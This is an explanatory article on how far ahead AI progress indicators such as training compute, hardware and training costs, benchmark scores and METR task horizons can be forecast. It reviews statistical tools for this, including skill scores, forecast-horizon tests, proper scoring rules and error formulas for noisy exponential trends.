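# How far ahead AI progress indicators can be predicted

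## The AI indicators and what it means to forecast them

AI progress indicators are quantities that researchers track over time to measure how fast artificial intelligence is changing. The best known are the computation used to train a system, the cost of that training, the system's test scores, and the length of the tasks it can finish. Several of these have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for years, and a common way to forecast AI is to extend the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that "large bets and policy discussions" about AI infrastructure depend on how quickly capabilities advance.

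How useful an extrapolated trend is depends on the *lead*, written τ, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A method's *forecast horizon* is the longest lead at which its forecasts still meet a stated standard of usefulness. For AI, the length of this horizon depends partly on what the indicators measure and how well they measure it.

### What the series count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems going back to 1950. Entries follow model releases, so they are not evenly spaced in time. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the institute's staff estimate training compute when developers do not publish it. For a language model, they can multiply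 6 × parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) × training examples × passes over the data. They can also multiply the chip time used in training by the chips' peak speed and utilisation. For example, OpenAI's ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI gives each one a 90% interval. The interval is a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models, 10 for less well-documented ones, and 31 for models such as GPT-4, where the evidence is secondhand reporting. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals more than two years.

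Cost covers three separate series, and they move in different directions:

- Hardware cost is usually expressed as chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI computes it quarterly from estimated sales and prices, and finds growth of about 49% a year since 2023. The speeds come from manufacturers' datasheets. The prices are softer, because most of these chips have no list price.
- Training cost, the bill for a frontier training run, is rising 3.5-fold a year in Epoch AI's figures. That is close to what one gets by dividing fivefold growth in compute by the 49% improvement in hardware.
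- The price of a given capability is what a user pays to reach a fixed test score with the cheapest model that can do it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived price lists with benchmark results and found that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

The price of a capability is the hardest of the three to measure. Within one science benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell between 1.7-fold a year at the lowest scores and 31-fold at the highest. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the milestone. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI tracked the price per token (a token is a fragment of text), while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of a whole run of the test, and recent models use many more tokens per question.

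A benchmark score is the percentage of questions or tasks in a fixed test that a model gets right. Developers and outside testers produce these scores, often around a model's release, and Epoch AI collects results from more than 40 tests. Chance adds noise to the scores, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a model that gets half the answers right on a 200-question test. The ceiling is a worse problem for forecasting, because no score can pass 100% and a rising straight-line forecast must eventually fail. Well before that, a test reaches *saturation*, where scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong systems. Gundlach and colleagues use the logit of a score Y, ln(Y/(1−Y)), which stretches the scale near its ends, so the step from 88% to 95% is about as large as the step from 50% to 73%.

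Another way to avoid the ceiling is to merge many tests into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. But a point on the index has no meaning outside it, as Nguyen and Fithian observe.

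Task horizons do have an outside unit, which is human working time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives AI models a suite of software tasks and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks against the clock. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. For each model they fit the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

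Here t is the time a task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the "50% time horizon". *Task horizon* is a safer name, because "time horizon" could be mistaken for how far ahead a forecast looks. One can forecast a task horizon of 40 hours two weeks or three years ahead. The task horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

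Task horizon measurements are noisy, and new ones come irregularly. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of 2 in both directions. The human timings add more uncertainty. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of roughly 3 of a task's "true" length, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid timing. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it was using at the time.

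### Logarithms, drift and volatility

Most of these series make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line on this scale. If y is the natural logarithm of the series, the *drift* μ is the average change in y per period, and the *doubling time* is ln 2/μ, or about 0.69/μ. A series that grows fivefold a year has a drift of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per year and a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

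*Volatility*, written K, is the standard deviation of those same period-to-period changes. Drift measures how fast the series moves on average, and volatility measures how unevenly it moves. Chip performance per dollar shows why a forecaster needs both. Epoch AI's quarterly data for 2023 to 2025 give a drift of about 0.085 per quarter, or 9% growth, and a slightly larger volatility of about 0.096. In seven of the eleven quarterly steps, performance per dollar moved by about 6% or less. In the other four, from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, it jumped by between 16% and 25% as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

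The slope of the trend in the same data depends on how it is calculated. Averaging the quarterly changes uses only the first and last values, and gives 40% growth a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49% (90% interval 36% to 66%) comes from fitting a line to all twelve quarters.

Another advantage of logarithms is that an error that multiplies every reading by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Errors in task horizons are roughly of this kind, since an easy batch of tasks raises every model's reading, so Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's reading. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic timing error could shift individual task horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend looks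 robust to errors in the timings, but less so to the choice of tasks. METR reported in January 2026 that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks.

### Four forms of forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted the longest task horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. At the time, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median guess was 24 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Taken alone, that median is a *point forecast*, a single predicted value.

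She also gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Together these make a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, here 60%. A *density forecast* gives a full probability distribution over outcomes, including how the remaining 40% is spread outside the interval. For instance, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale fits Cotra's three numbers closely, and it would put the chance of a task horizon above 48 hours at about 12%. Someone preparing for the extreme case needs that probability, which the interval doesn't give.

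A *scenario set* is several distinct, internally consistent futures used together for planning, with or without probabilities. Epoch AI used one to project how many AI models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It included a median extrapolation, a "conservative" scenario and an "aggressive" scenario, and the projected counts for 2030 range from tens to hundreds. The shaded 80% intervals in the projection cover only uncertainty in the inputs that stay the same across scenarios, such as hardware price-performance, so none of them is an 80% interval for the overall outcome.

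### Lead, and the two senses of forecast horizon

Small disagreements about a growth rate produce larger disagreements about an indicator's value the further ahead the forecast looks. In the task-horizon data, for example, METR found a doubling time of about 7 months for the whole period from 2019 and about 4.3 months for the models since 2023.

| Lead | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Ratio |
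|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8× | 2.8× | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3× | 8× | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 10.8× | 64× | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 35× | 512× | 14.5 |

The ratio between the two forecasts is 2 raised to the power τ(1/4 − 1/7), with τ in months, so it doubles about every nine months. At a lead of six months, the choice of doubling time makes little difference compared with the measurement noise. Starting from a task horizon of five hours, the forecasts for one year ahead are 16 and 40 hours, a range almost exactly as wide as Cotra's interval. For two years ahead, they are 54 and 320 hours, or a bit over a working week and two months of full-time work.

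At what lead, then, does a forecast stop being useful? The answer depends on the standard, and there are two in use.

The *relative* forecast horizon is the longest lead time up to which a method still beats a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the past average". Forecasters usually compare the two methods' mean squared errors and compute a skill score from them. The *absolute* horizon is the longest lead time up to which the error stays small enough for a given decision. The person deciding sets a tolerated factor c and a required probability p. The absolute horizon is then the largest τ such that, at every lead time up to τ, forecast and outcome differ by no more than a factor of c with probability at least p.

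A forecast can do well by the relative standard and still be too inaccurate for a planner to use. Suppose a planner assumes that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year, but it actually grows fourfold, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend. After three years, the forecast is too high by a factor of almost 2. A "no change" forecast would have been too low by a factor of 64, so the trend forecast still does very well by the relative standard. But if the planner can tolerate an error of at most 1.5-fold, the forecast fails after about 22 months. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a planner building one would need the forecast to stay within that error for slightly longer than it does.

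A forecaster can also have a short relative horizon and still be accurate enough for practical use. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. A forecaster who did no better than predicting "no change" over that period had a relative horizon of zero, but was still accurate enough for most budgets more than a year ahead.

Measurement noise also sets a minimum absolute error for any forecasting method. Some weeks after her prediction, Cotra reported a new estimate of about 12 hours for the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate is too imprecise for someone who needs to know the task horizon to within a factor of 1.5, even though it involves no forecasting.

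## Measuring how far ahead a forecast beats a baseline

To find a method's relative forecast horizon, a forecaster needs past errors at several leads, both for the method and for the baseline. At each lead τ, one averages the squared errors of each and compares the two averages:

skill(τ) = 1 − (method's mean squared error at τ) / (baseline's mean squared error at τ)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Forecasts worse than the baseline have negative skill, with no lower limit. Because skill is calculated from squared errors, it somewhat overstates the reduction in typical error. For example, halving the mean squared error gives a skill of 0.5 but makes the typical error only 29% smaller.

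For a series like GDP growth, forecast skill starts high, drops steeply over the first few steps of lead and then stays just above zero. The relative horizon is the lead at which skill falls to zero, or to a small cutoff that the user chooses. For a steadily growing series, which includes most AI indicators, skill can instead start low and rise with lead.

### Skill in a series with a fixed average

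The falling curve is easiest to derive for a first-order autoregression, a series whose distance from its long-run average is a fixed multiple φ of the previous distance plus a random shock. If φ is between −1 and 1, the series is *stationary*, meaning it keeps returning to the same average, with the same spread around it.

Let y be the distance from the average and σ² the variance of the shocks. The best forecast h steps ahead is φʰy. Its error consists of the h shocks still to come, each shrunk by φ for every step that follows it, so

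error variance = σ²(1 + φ² + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²).

The natural baseline is to forecast the average every time, and its error variance is the variance of the series, σ²/(1 − φ²). The forecast's error variance at h steps is 1 − φ²ʰ times that, so its skill is φ²ʰ. With φ = 0.8, skill is 0.64 at one step, 0.26 at three, 0.11 at five and 0.01 at ten.

Skill in this example never quite reaches zero, so the horizon depends on a cutoff. In *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, Galbraith (1999) called skill against the sample average "forecast content". He defined the *content horizon* as the lead beyond which content is zero or negative, and the δ-level content horizon as the last lead at which content is at least δ. For φ = 0.8, the δ-level horizon is eight steps if δ is 0.02 and five if δ is 0.10.

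In practice, forecasters also have to estimate φ and the average. Galbraith derived a formula that includes this estimation error. With 100 past observations and φ = 0.8, it gives a content of 0.256 at three steps, only slightly below the 0.262 without estimation error. At long leads, the noise from estimating extra parameters can outweigh the little information that remains. In one of his simulations, of a series that depends on its last two values, content 20 steps ahead was −0.009, meaning the plain average would have done slightly better.

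Meteorologists had long known that daily temperature forecasts carry information for about ten days. Galbraith wanted similar figures for economics, partly as "a check on charlatanism". He found a content horizon of about two quarters for GDP growth in Canada and the United States. The horizon for inflation was 24 months in Canada and 40 in the United States.

These horizons depend on how the data are expressed. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated them for 19 Canadian and US series and found much more forecast content in 12-month inflation than in one-month inflation. Consecutive 12-month rates share eleven months of price changes, so each one is a good predictor of the next. A quarterly series of year-on-year growth in training compute would have the same property, since consecutive values would share nine months.

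Galbraith and Tkacz also warn that a shift in the average can make a horizon look longer than it is. If inflation settles at a lower level halfway through the sample, its distance from the whole-sample average persists for years and looks predictable. They surveyed about eighty published forecasting studies and found that, for GDP and industrial production, the median study included forecasts beyond the content horizon.

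### Why error should not fall with lead

The expected error of an optimal forecast for a given date cannot fall as the lead grows, because someone forecasting December's value in November knows everything they knew in June and could repeat June's forecast. Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, built tests on this rule. They also tested whether the average squared forecast shrinks as the lead grows, as it should, because a good forecaster with less information stays closer to the average. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, extended the error rule to quantile forecasts, such as a forecast of the 90th percentile.

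The rule doesn't require error to grow evenly. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) fitted a simple model to forecasts of German annual GDP growth. As the horizon lengthens, the model's typical error is almost flat for the first 10 weeks back from the end of the target year, climbs steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks, and is nearly flat again beyond 80 weeks. Their 80% interval in mid-September is about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year's growth and ±2 points for the next year's.

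The rule gives an easy way to check AI forecasts. If a forecaster's two-year forecasts of a set of outcomes have smaller errors than their one-year forecasts of the same outcomes, either there are too few outcomes to judge by, or the one-year forecasts made poor use of what happened in the intervening year.

### Testing whether any skill is left

A positive skill in a small sample can be luck. The usual way to compare two forecasts is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For every target date, the analyst subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's, then divides the average difference by its standard error. The standard error must allow for correlation between the differences, because multi-step forecasts made close together cover overlapping periods. The analyst compares the result with a standard normal distribution to test the null hypothesis that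 the two forecasts have the same expected squared error.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, showed that the bell curve is wrong for this test when the baseline is the average. Almost any forecasting model contains the average as a special case. The autoregression, for example, becomes the average when φ is zero. If the model has no predictive power at some lead, its forecasts become nearly the same as the baseline's, and the remaining differences are mostly estimation error. Using the bell curve anyway makes the test very weak. In one simulation with 50 forecasts of a series that was predictable one step ahead, the ordinary test detected the predictability in 12% of samples, and a corrected version detected it in 71%.

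The null hypothesis of Breitung and Knüppel's own test is that, at lead h, the forecast's mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the outcome. The analyst tests one step ahead, then two, and so on, and stops at the first lead where the test does not reject this hypothesis. The lead before that is the estimated limit, h*. Their alternative test regresses outcomes on forecasts and tests whether the slope is positive. In the same simulation, it falsely detected skill at two steps in 4% of samples, compared with 13% for the first test.

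They applied both versions of the test to the average forecasts that Consensus Economics, a survey firm, collected between 1996 and 2016 for the G7 countries and the euro area. The median limit for quarterly GDP growth was 1.5 quarters with the first version and 2 with the second. For inflation it was three quarters with both. But the survey asks for year-on-year inflation, so forecasters already know part of the price change when they start, and this alone should give a limit of about three quarters.

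An estimated limit like this is the longest lead at which a test detects skill, and actual skill can extend much further. Breitung and Knüppel simulated an autoregression with φ = 0.42, which has some skill at every lead, although only 0.03 at two steps. The tests most often put the limit at one step. They put it at four steps, the longest lead simulated, in only 1% to 3% of samples, even with 50 or 100 forecasts. Many AI series have fewer observations than that, so a test that finds no skill at two years is weak evidence that there is none.

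### Why a trending series is different

Everything so far has relied on a long-run average, which the logarithm of an exponentially growing series doesn't have. The average of its past values is far below its current value, so almost any sensible forecast will beat that average by a wide margin. Breitung and Knüppel point out that in such a series, skill against the average tends towards 1 as the sample grows, whether or not the forecasts are informative.

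Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, get round this by comparing the forecast with itself at a longer lead:

P(j, k) = 1 − (expected loss at lead j) / (expected loss at lead k), with j shorter than k.

The loss can be squared error or any other penalty that grows with the size of the miss. P is zero when the forecast is no more accurate at the short lead than at the long one. Diebold and Kilian put bootstrap intervals (from resampled data) around their estimates of P, but don't formally test whether it is zero. For US investment, they set the long lead, k, at 40 quarters. Predictability of private investment was close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% at one year and essentially zero beyond two years. For investment in structures, it was still above 20% five years ahead, though with a wide interval.

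In a random walk, which moves by an independent shock each period, the error variance grows in proportion to lead, so P is 1 − j/k. When j is 10 quarters, P is 0.75 if k is 40 but 0.5 if k is 20. P therefore measures how quickly errors build up between two chosen leads, not whether the forecast beats a simpler one.

For a series that grows, the simplest rival is "no change". Suppose that the logarithm of the series is a random walk with drift, so that each period it moves by μ plus an independent shock with standard deviation K. Over τ periods, "no change" misses the whole drift, μτ, as well as the accumulated shocks, and its mean squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². The drift forecast adds τ times the average of the last m changes. Its mean squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where the second term is there because m changes give only an estimate of μ. Therefore

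skill(τ) = 1 − K²(τ + τ²/m) / (K²τ + μ²τ²).

Writing r for μ/K and simplifying gives

skill(τ) = τ(r² − 1/m) / (1 + r²τ).

The sign of this expression depends only on whether r² is larger than 1/m, and not on the lead. The drift forecast therefore beats the baseline at every lead if the true drift is larger than the standard error of its estimate, K/√m, and at no lead otherwise. When it does beat the baseline, its skill rises with lead towards 1 − 1/(mr²). As long as the model holds, the relative horizon is either unlimited or zero.

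For example, the quarterly data on chip performance per dollar have μ ≈ 0.085, K ≈ 0.096 and m = 11. Here r² is about 0.78, well above 1/m, or 1/11. The table shows root mean squared errors, converted from logarithms to multiplicative factors.

| Lead | Typical error, drift forecast | Typical error, "no change" | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.11× | 1.14× | 0.39 |
| 1 year | 1.25× | 1.48× | 0.67 |
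| 2 years | 1.43× | 2.08× | 0.76 |
| 3 years | 1.62× | 2.92× | 0.80 |

The drift forecast's skill relative to the baseline doubles between one quarter and three years ahead, even though the forecast gets steadily less accurate. Its horizon has no limit if the only test is beating the baseline. But if a buyer needs the forecast to be within a factor of 1.3 with a probability of two thirds, it meets that standard for only five quarters, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

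Diebold and Kilian's measure, P, falls over the same leads. With k set at 12 quarters and a known drift, P is 0.92 at one quarter, 0.67 at one year and zero at three years. This is consistent with the skill curve because P depends on how quickly the forecast's own errors grow, while skill also depends on how quickly the errors of the "no change" forecast grow.

The figures in the table are probably too precise. They are calculated as if the estimates from eleven quarterly changes were the true values and the drift stayed the same for the whole three years. They also depend on shocks being independent, although the four large jumps in this series came close together.

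### Choosing a fair baseline

For many AI indicators, a "no change" baseline is too easy to beat. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so any forecast of between 1.1-fold and 20-fold growth over the next year will beat "no change" if the trend continues. High skill against this baseline is therefore evidence of little more than a trend in the series. The baseline is harder to beat where drift is small compared with volatility, or where a benchmark is close to its maximum score.

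Another simple baseline assumes that the latest growth rate will continue. This is the drift forecast with m = 1. Its mean squared error is K²(τ + τ²), so one unusual quarter can make the whole forecast badly wrong. In the chip example, this baseline does worse than "no change" at every lead, and the eleven-quarter average has a skill of 0.73 against it at one year. However, it adjusts immediately when the underlying growth rate changes, while a long average can take years.

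For a series with a trend, the baseline is the long-run growth rate, which plays the same role as the average of a stationary series. Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to the changes in trending data, so a forecast has to beat the average change. A forecaster who extends the long-run trend has zero skill by this standard, because the forecast is the baseline. This standard seems right for judging anyone who claims to know something beyond the trend, such as that progress is about to speed up.

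A made-up example illustrates how much the baseline matters. Suppose the longest task horizon is 5 hours, a forecaster predicts it will be 24 hours in a year, and it turns out to be 30. One outcome is too few to estimate skill, but applying the same formula to logarithms gives the following results.

| Baseline | Baseline's forecast | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours | 0.98 |
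| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 0.86 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 40 hours | 0.40 |

Both doubling times are close to METR's estimates for the periods from 2019 onwards and from 2023 onwards. "The long-run growth rate" therefore depends on the start date, which evaluators should choose before they know the outcome. Otherwise they could easily pick the date that makes the forecaster look best.

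A fair baseline also uses only information that was available when the forecast was made. Breitung and Knüppel's original test used the average over the evaluation period itself, which nobody could have used as a forecast. The published version (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021) added tests against the *recursive mean*, the average of the data up to the date of each forecast. The equivalent for AI is the growth rate up to that date, recalculated for each new forecast. This is probably the best main baseline for most AI series, with "no change" as a second baseline.

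### Scoring whole distributions

Squared error can score only a single-number forecast. A density forecast needs a score that covers the whole distribution and gives forecasters no reason to report something they don't believe. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution given the available information.

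For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Cotra's three numbers implied a chance of about 12% that the longest task horizon would pass 48 hours. A forecaster who believes this expects a penalty of 0.12(1 − q)² + 0.88q², which is lowest when they state their actual belief, q = 0.12. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, they would expect 0.12 + 0.76q, which is lowest at q = 0, so they would do best by calling the event impossible.

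The continuous ranked probability score extends this to a full distribution by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so single numbers and full distributions can be scored on the same scale. Individual percentiles can also be scored. For the 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.2 per unit when it is below. Skill can be calculated from any of these scores as before, with average scores in place of mean squared errors.

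Pohle also generalised a way of splitting scores that the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed in 1973:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration (lower is better).

Uncertainty is the variation in the outcomes, which the forecaster can't change. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate situations that turn out differently. Miscalibration is systematic error, as when events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Pohle argues that checking calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

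For squared error, uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, which is also the error of always forecasting the average. Skill against the average is therefore (resolution − miscalibration)/uncertainty, and it can fall to zero because resolution is low or because miscalibration is high. In the earlier autoregression with φ = 0.8, carrying today's value forward five steps gives a resolution of 0.11 of the variance and a miscalibration of 0.45, so skill is −0.34. These forecasts still contain information, and shrinking each one's distance from the average to a third of its original size removes the miscalibration and raises skill to 0.11.

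Breitung and Knüppel's two tests can disagree because bias counts against a forecast in the test of squared error but not in the test of the regression slope. For Italian GDP growth, the squared-error test put the furthest useful horizon at one quarter, and the slope test put it at five. Breitung and Knüppel suggest biased forecasts as a possible reason for such gaps.

Forecasts can lose resolution and become more miscalibrated as lead time grows. Pohle found that the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and GDP growth had considerable resolution at short leads for most percentiles. Resolution declined gradually towards zero at longer leads, and beyond that point miscalibration often rose. Fosten and colleagues tested a standard model's forecasts of extreme losses on the S&P 500 share index, one to ten trading days ahead. Miscalibration grew with lead and was worse for the more extreme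 percentiles. The model tended to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in stressful ones.

Separating the components takes many pairs of forecasts and outcomes, because one has to estimate what usually happens after each kind of forecast. Pohle does this only for point forecasts, including single percentiles, because full distributions have too many dimensions to compare this way. With only a handful of yearly AI forecasts, one can calculate the average score but can't reliably tell whether a poor score comes from missing information or from an easily corrected bias.

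## How errors grow in a noisy exponential trend

Few AI series are long enough to measure the errors of forecasts made several years ahead. The alternative is to assume a model of how the series moves and calculate the errors from it. The size of the long-range errors then depends mainly on whether an unusually good or bad year has a lasting effect.

### Fixed trends and random walks

In a *fixed trend*, the logarithm of the series follows a straight line with temporary noise around it:

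yₜ = a + μt + eₜ

The noise eₜ affects only period t. In a random walk with drift, by contrast, each shock nₜ permanently moves the level from which the series continues:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Suppose a product's price is 20% above its trend this year. If the trend is fixed, the best forecast for next year is the trend price. If the price follows a random walk, the forecast starts from this year's price, so every later forecast is 20% higher than if this year's price had been on trend.

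Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a fixed trend to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009 in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Costs had recently risen above this trend, so their forecast drops sharply in its first year, which a random-walk forecast would not have done.

If the forecaster knows the true slope, the error of a fixed-trend forecast doesn't grow with lead. With 10% noise, the typical error is 10% both next year and in 25 years. In a random walk with yearly shocks of 10%, the error variance grows in proportion to lead, so the typical error is a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.4 after ten and 1.6 after 25.

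In practice the slope is uncertain, and the wrong model can badly understate that uncertainty. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to eleven yearly values of a random walk with volatility K. The slope is a reasonable estimate of the drift, with a true standard error of about 0.33K. But the usual regression formula, which assumes independent noise around the line, typically gives about 0.09K, so the analyst's interval for the growth rate would be almost four times too narrow.

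A short series is rarely enough to tell which model is right. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that most of their technology series were too short for the standard tests. They chose the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

Still, the random walk is not a safe default. A series with permanent shocks has a *unit root*. In the simulations in *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006), assuming too many unit roots badly damaged long-term forecasts, while assuming too few did little harm. For example, if the true process is a fixed trend, a forecast that starts from the latest value carries that value's noise into the future. With eleven yearly values, its mean squared error ten years ahead is nearly twice that of a fitted line.

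### Deriving the error formula

The drift forecast takes the current value and adds τ times μ̂, the average of the last m changes. The actual outcome is the current value plus τμ plus the next τ shocks. Subtracting one from the other leaves two terms:

error = (sum of the next τ shocks) + τ(μ − μ̂)

The first term is the sum of τ independent shocks, each with variance K², so its variance is K²τ.

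The second term comes from misestimating the drift. The drift estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies this estimate by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

Future shocks are independent of the past ones that affected μ̂, so the two variances add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The earlier table of errors for chip performance per dollar uses this formula. The two terms are equal when τ = m. With ten past changes, misestimated drift contributes a tenth as much variance as new shocks one year ahead, the same amount ten years ahead and twice as much twenty years ahead. The typical error therefore grows roughly with the square root of lead at first, and later almost in proportion to lead. The drift itself doesn't appear in the formula, so a fast-growing and a slow-growing series with the same volatility have the same percentage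 errors.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility K, and with a short sample the estimate K̂ can be too small by chance. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the forecast error divided by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) follows a *Student t distribution* with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard errors either way if K is known, 1.83 if it is estimated from ten changes, and 2.13 if it is estimated from five.

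Farmer and Lafond note that the econometrician M. Sampson published a more general version of the variance formula in 1991. Their contribution was to account for K being estimated and to test the resulting distribution on many technologies at once. Dividing each error by the volatility estimated at the time puts the errors for milk and memory chips on the same scale.

### When shocks are correlated

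Independent shocks partly cancel out. If a good year tends to follow a good year, they cancel less and the errors grow faster. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next period:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

When θ is zero, the changes are independent. A θ of 0.63 implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. Some correlation can come from averaging the data, because consecutive changes in the yearly averages of a random walk are correlated.

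If the forecaster keeps using the simple drift forecast, the error variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

For long leads and long samples, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler approximation that multiplies the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). This factor is 1.9 when θ = 0.63.

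### Backtests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. For each year with enough history, they estimated drift and volatility from the latest five changes and forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would imply. Setting θ to 0.63 removed most of this discrepancy. To check whether chance could explain the rest, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same number and lengths of series. The distribution of errors was consistent with θ = 0.63 but not with θ = 0.25, and θ = 0 fitted worst.

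However, they chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors. When they estimated θ from the year-to-year changes, the weighted average was only 0.25. The larger value may therefore include the effect of something else that makes forecasts worse, such as changes in drift. Lafond and colleagues describe the correlated noise as partly a way to make the theoretical errors as large as the observed ones. In their test on 51 technologies, a correlation parameter of 0.19 was enough to do this. That value raises the mean squared error of long-range forecasts by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.9 for θ = 0.63, so the right size of the correction remains uncertain.

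Forecast errors fell as the estimation window grew from 4 to 16 changes, roughly as expected if drift and volatility are stable. If growth rates had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

The 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because many overlap and long series produce far more forecasts than short ones. US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of them, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight didn't change the results qualitatively. The sample is still mostly chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and only four are computer or electronics hardware.

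The selection of technologies also used hindsight. Farmer and Lafond tested each complete series for improvement and dropped 13 technologies that failed, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which trends would continue. The reported errors therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and the errors for all technologies that once looked promising are probably larger.

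Faster-improving technologies were also noisier. A straight line fitted across the 53 technologies gives

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly improvement rate in logarithms),

and explains 87% of the variation in volatility. The price of DRAM, a type of computer memory, fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year with a volatility of 0.38. For low-density polyethylene, a plastic, the figures were 0.10 and 0.06. Farmer and Lafond suggest that there could be a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

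This makes levels, but not necessarily dates, harder to forecast for fast technologies. Dividing the error in the level by the drift gives the error in timing. For fast technologies, volatility is very roughly three quarters of drift, so their timing errors would be similar. A memory price forecast that is off by a factor of 1.6 is only about a year early or late.

### Does time or production drive the trend?

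The drift forecast uses only time as an input. Researchers call this *Moore's law*, in the broad sense that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The main alternative is *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture. It predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

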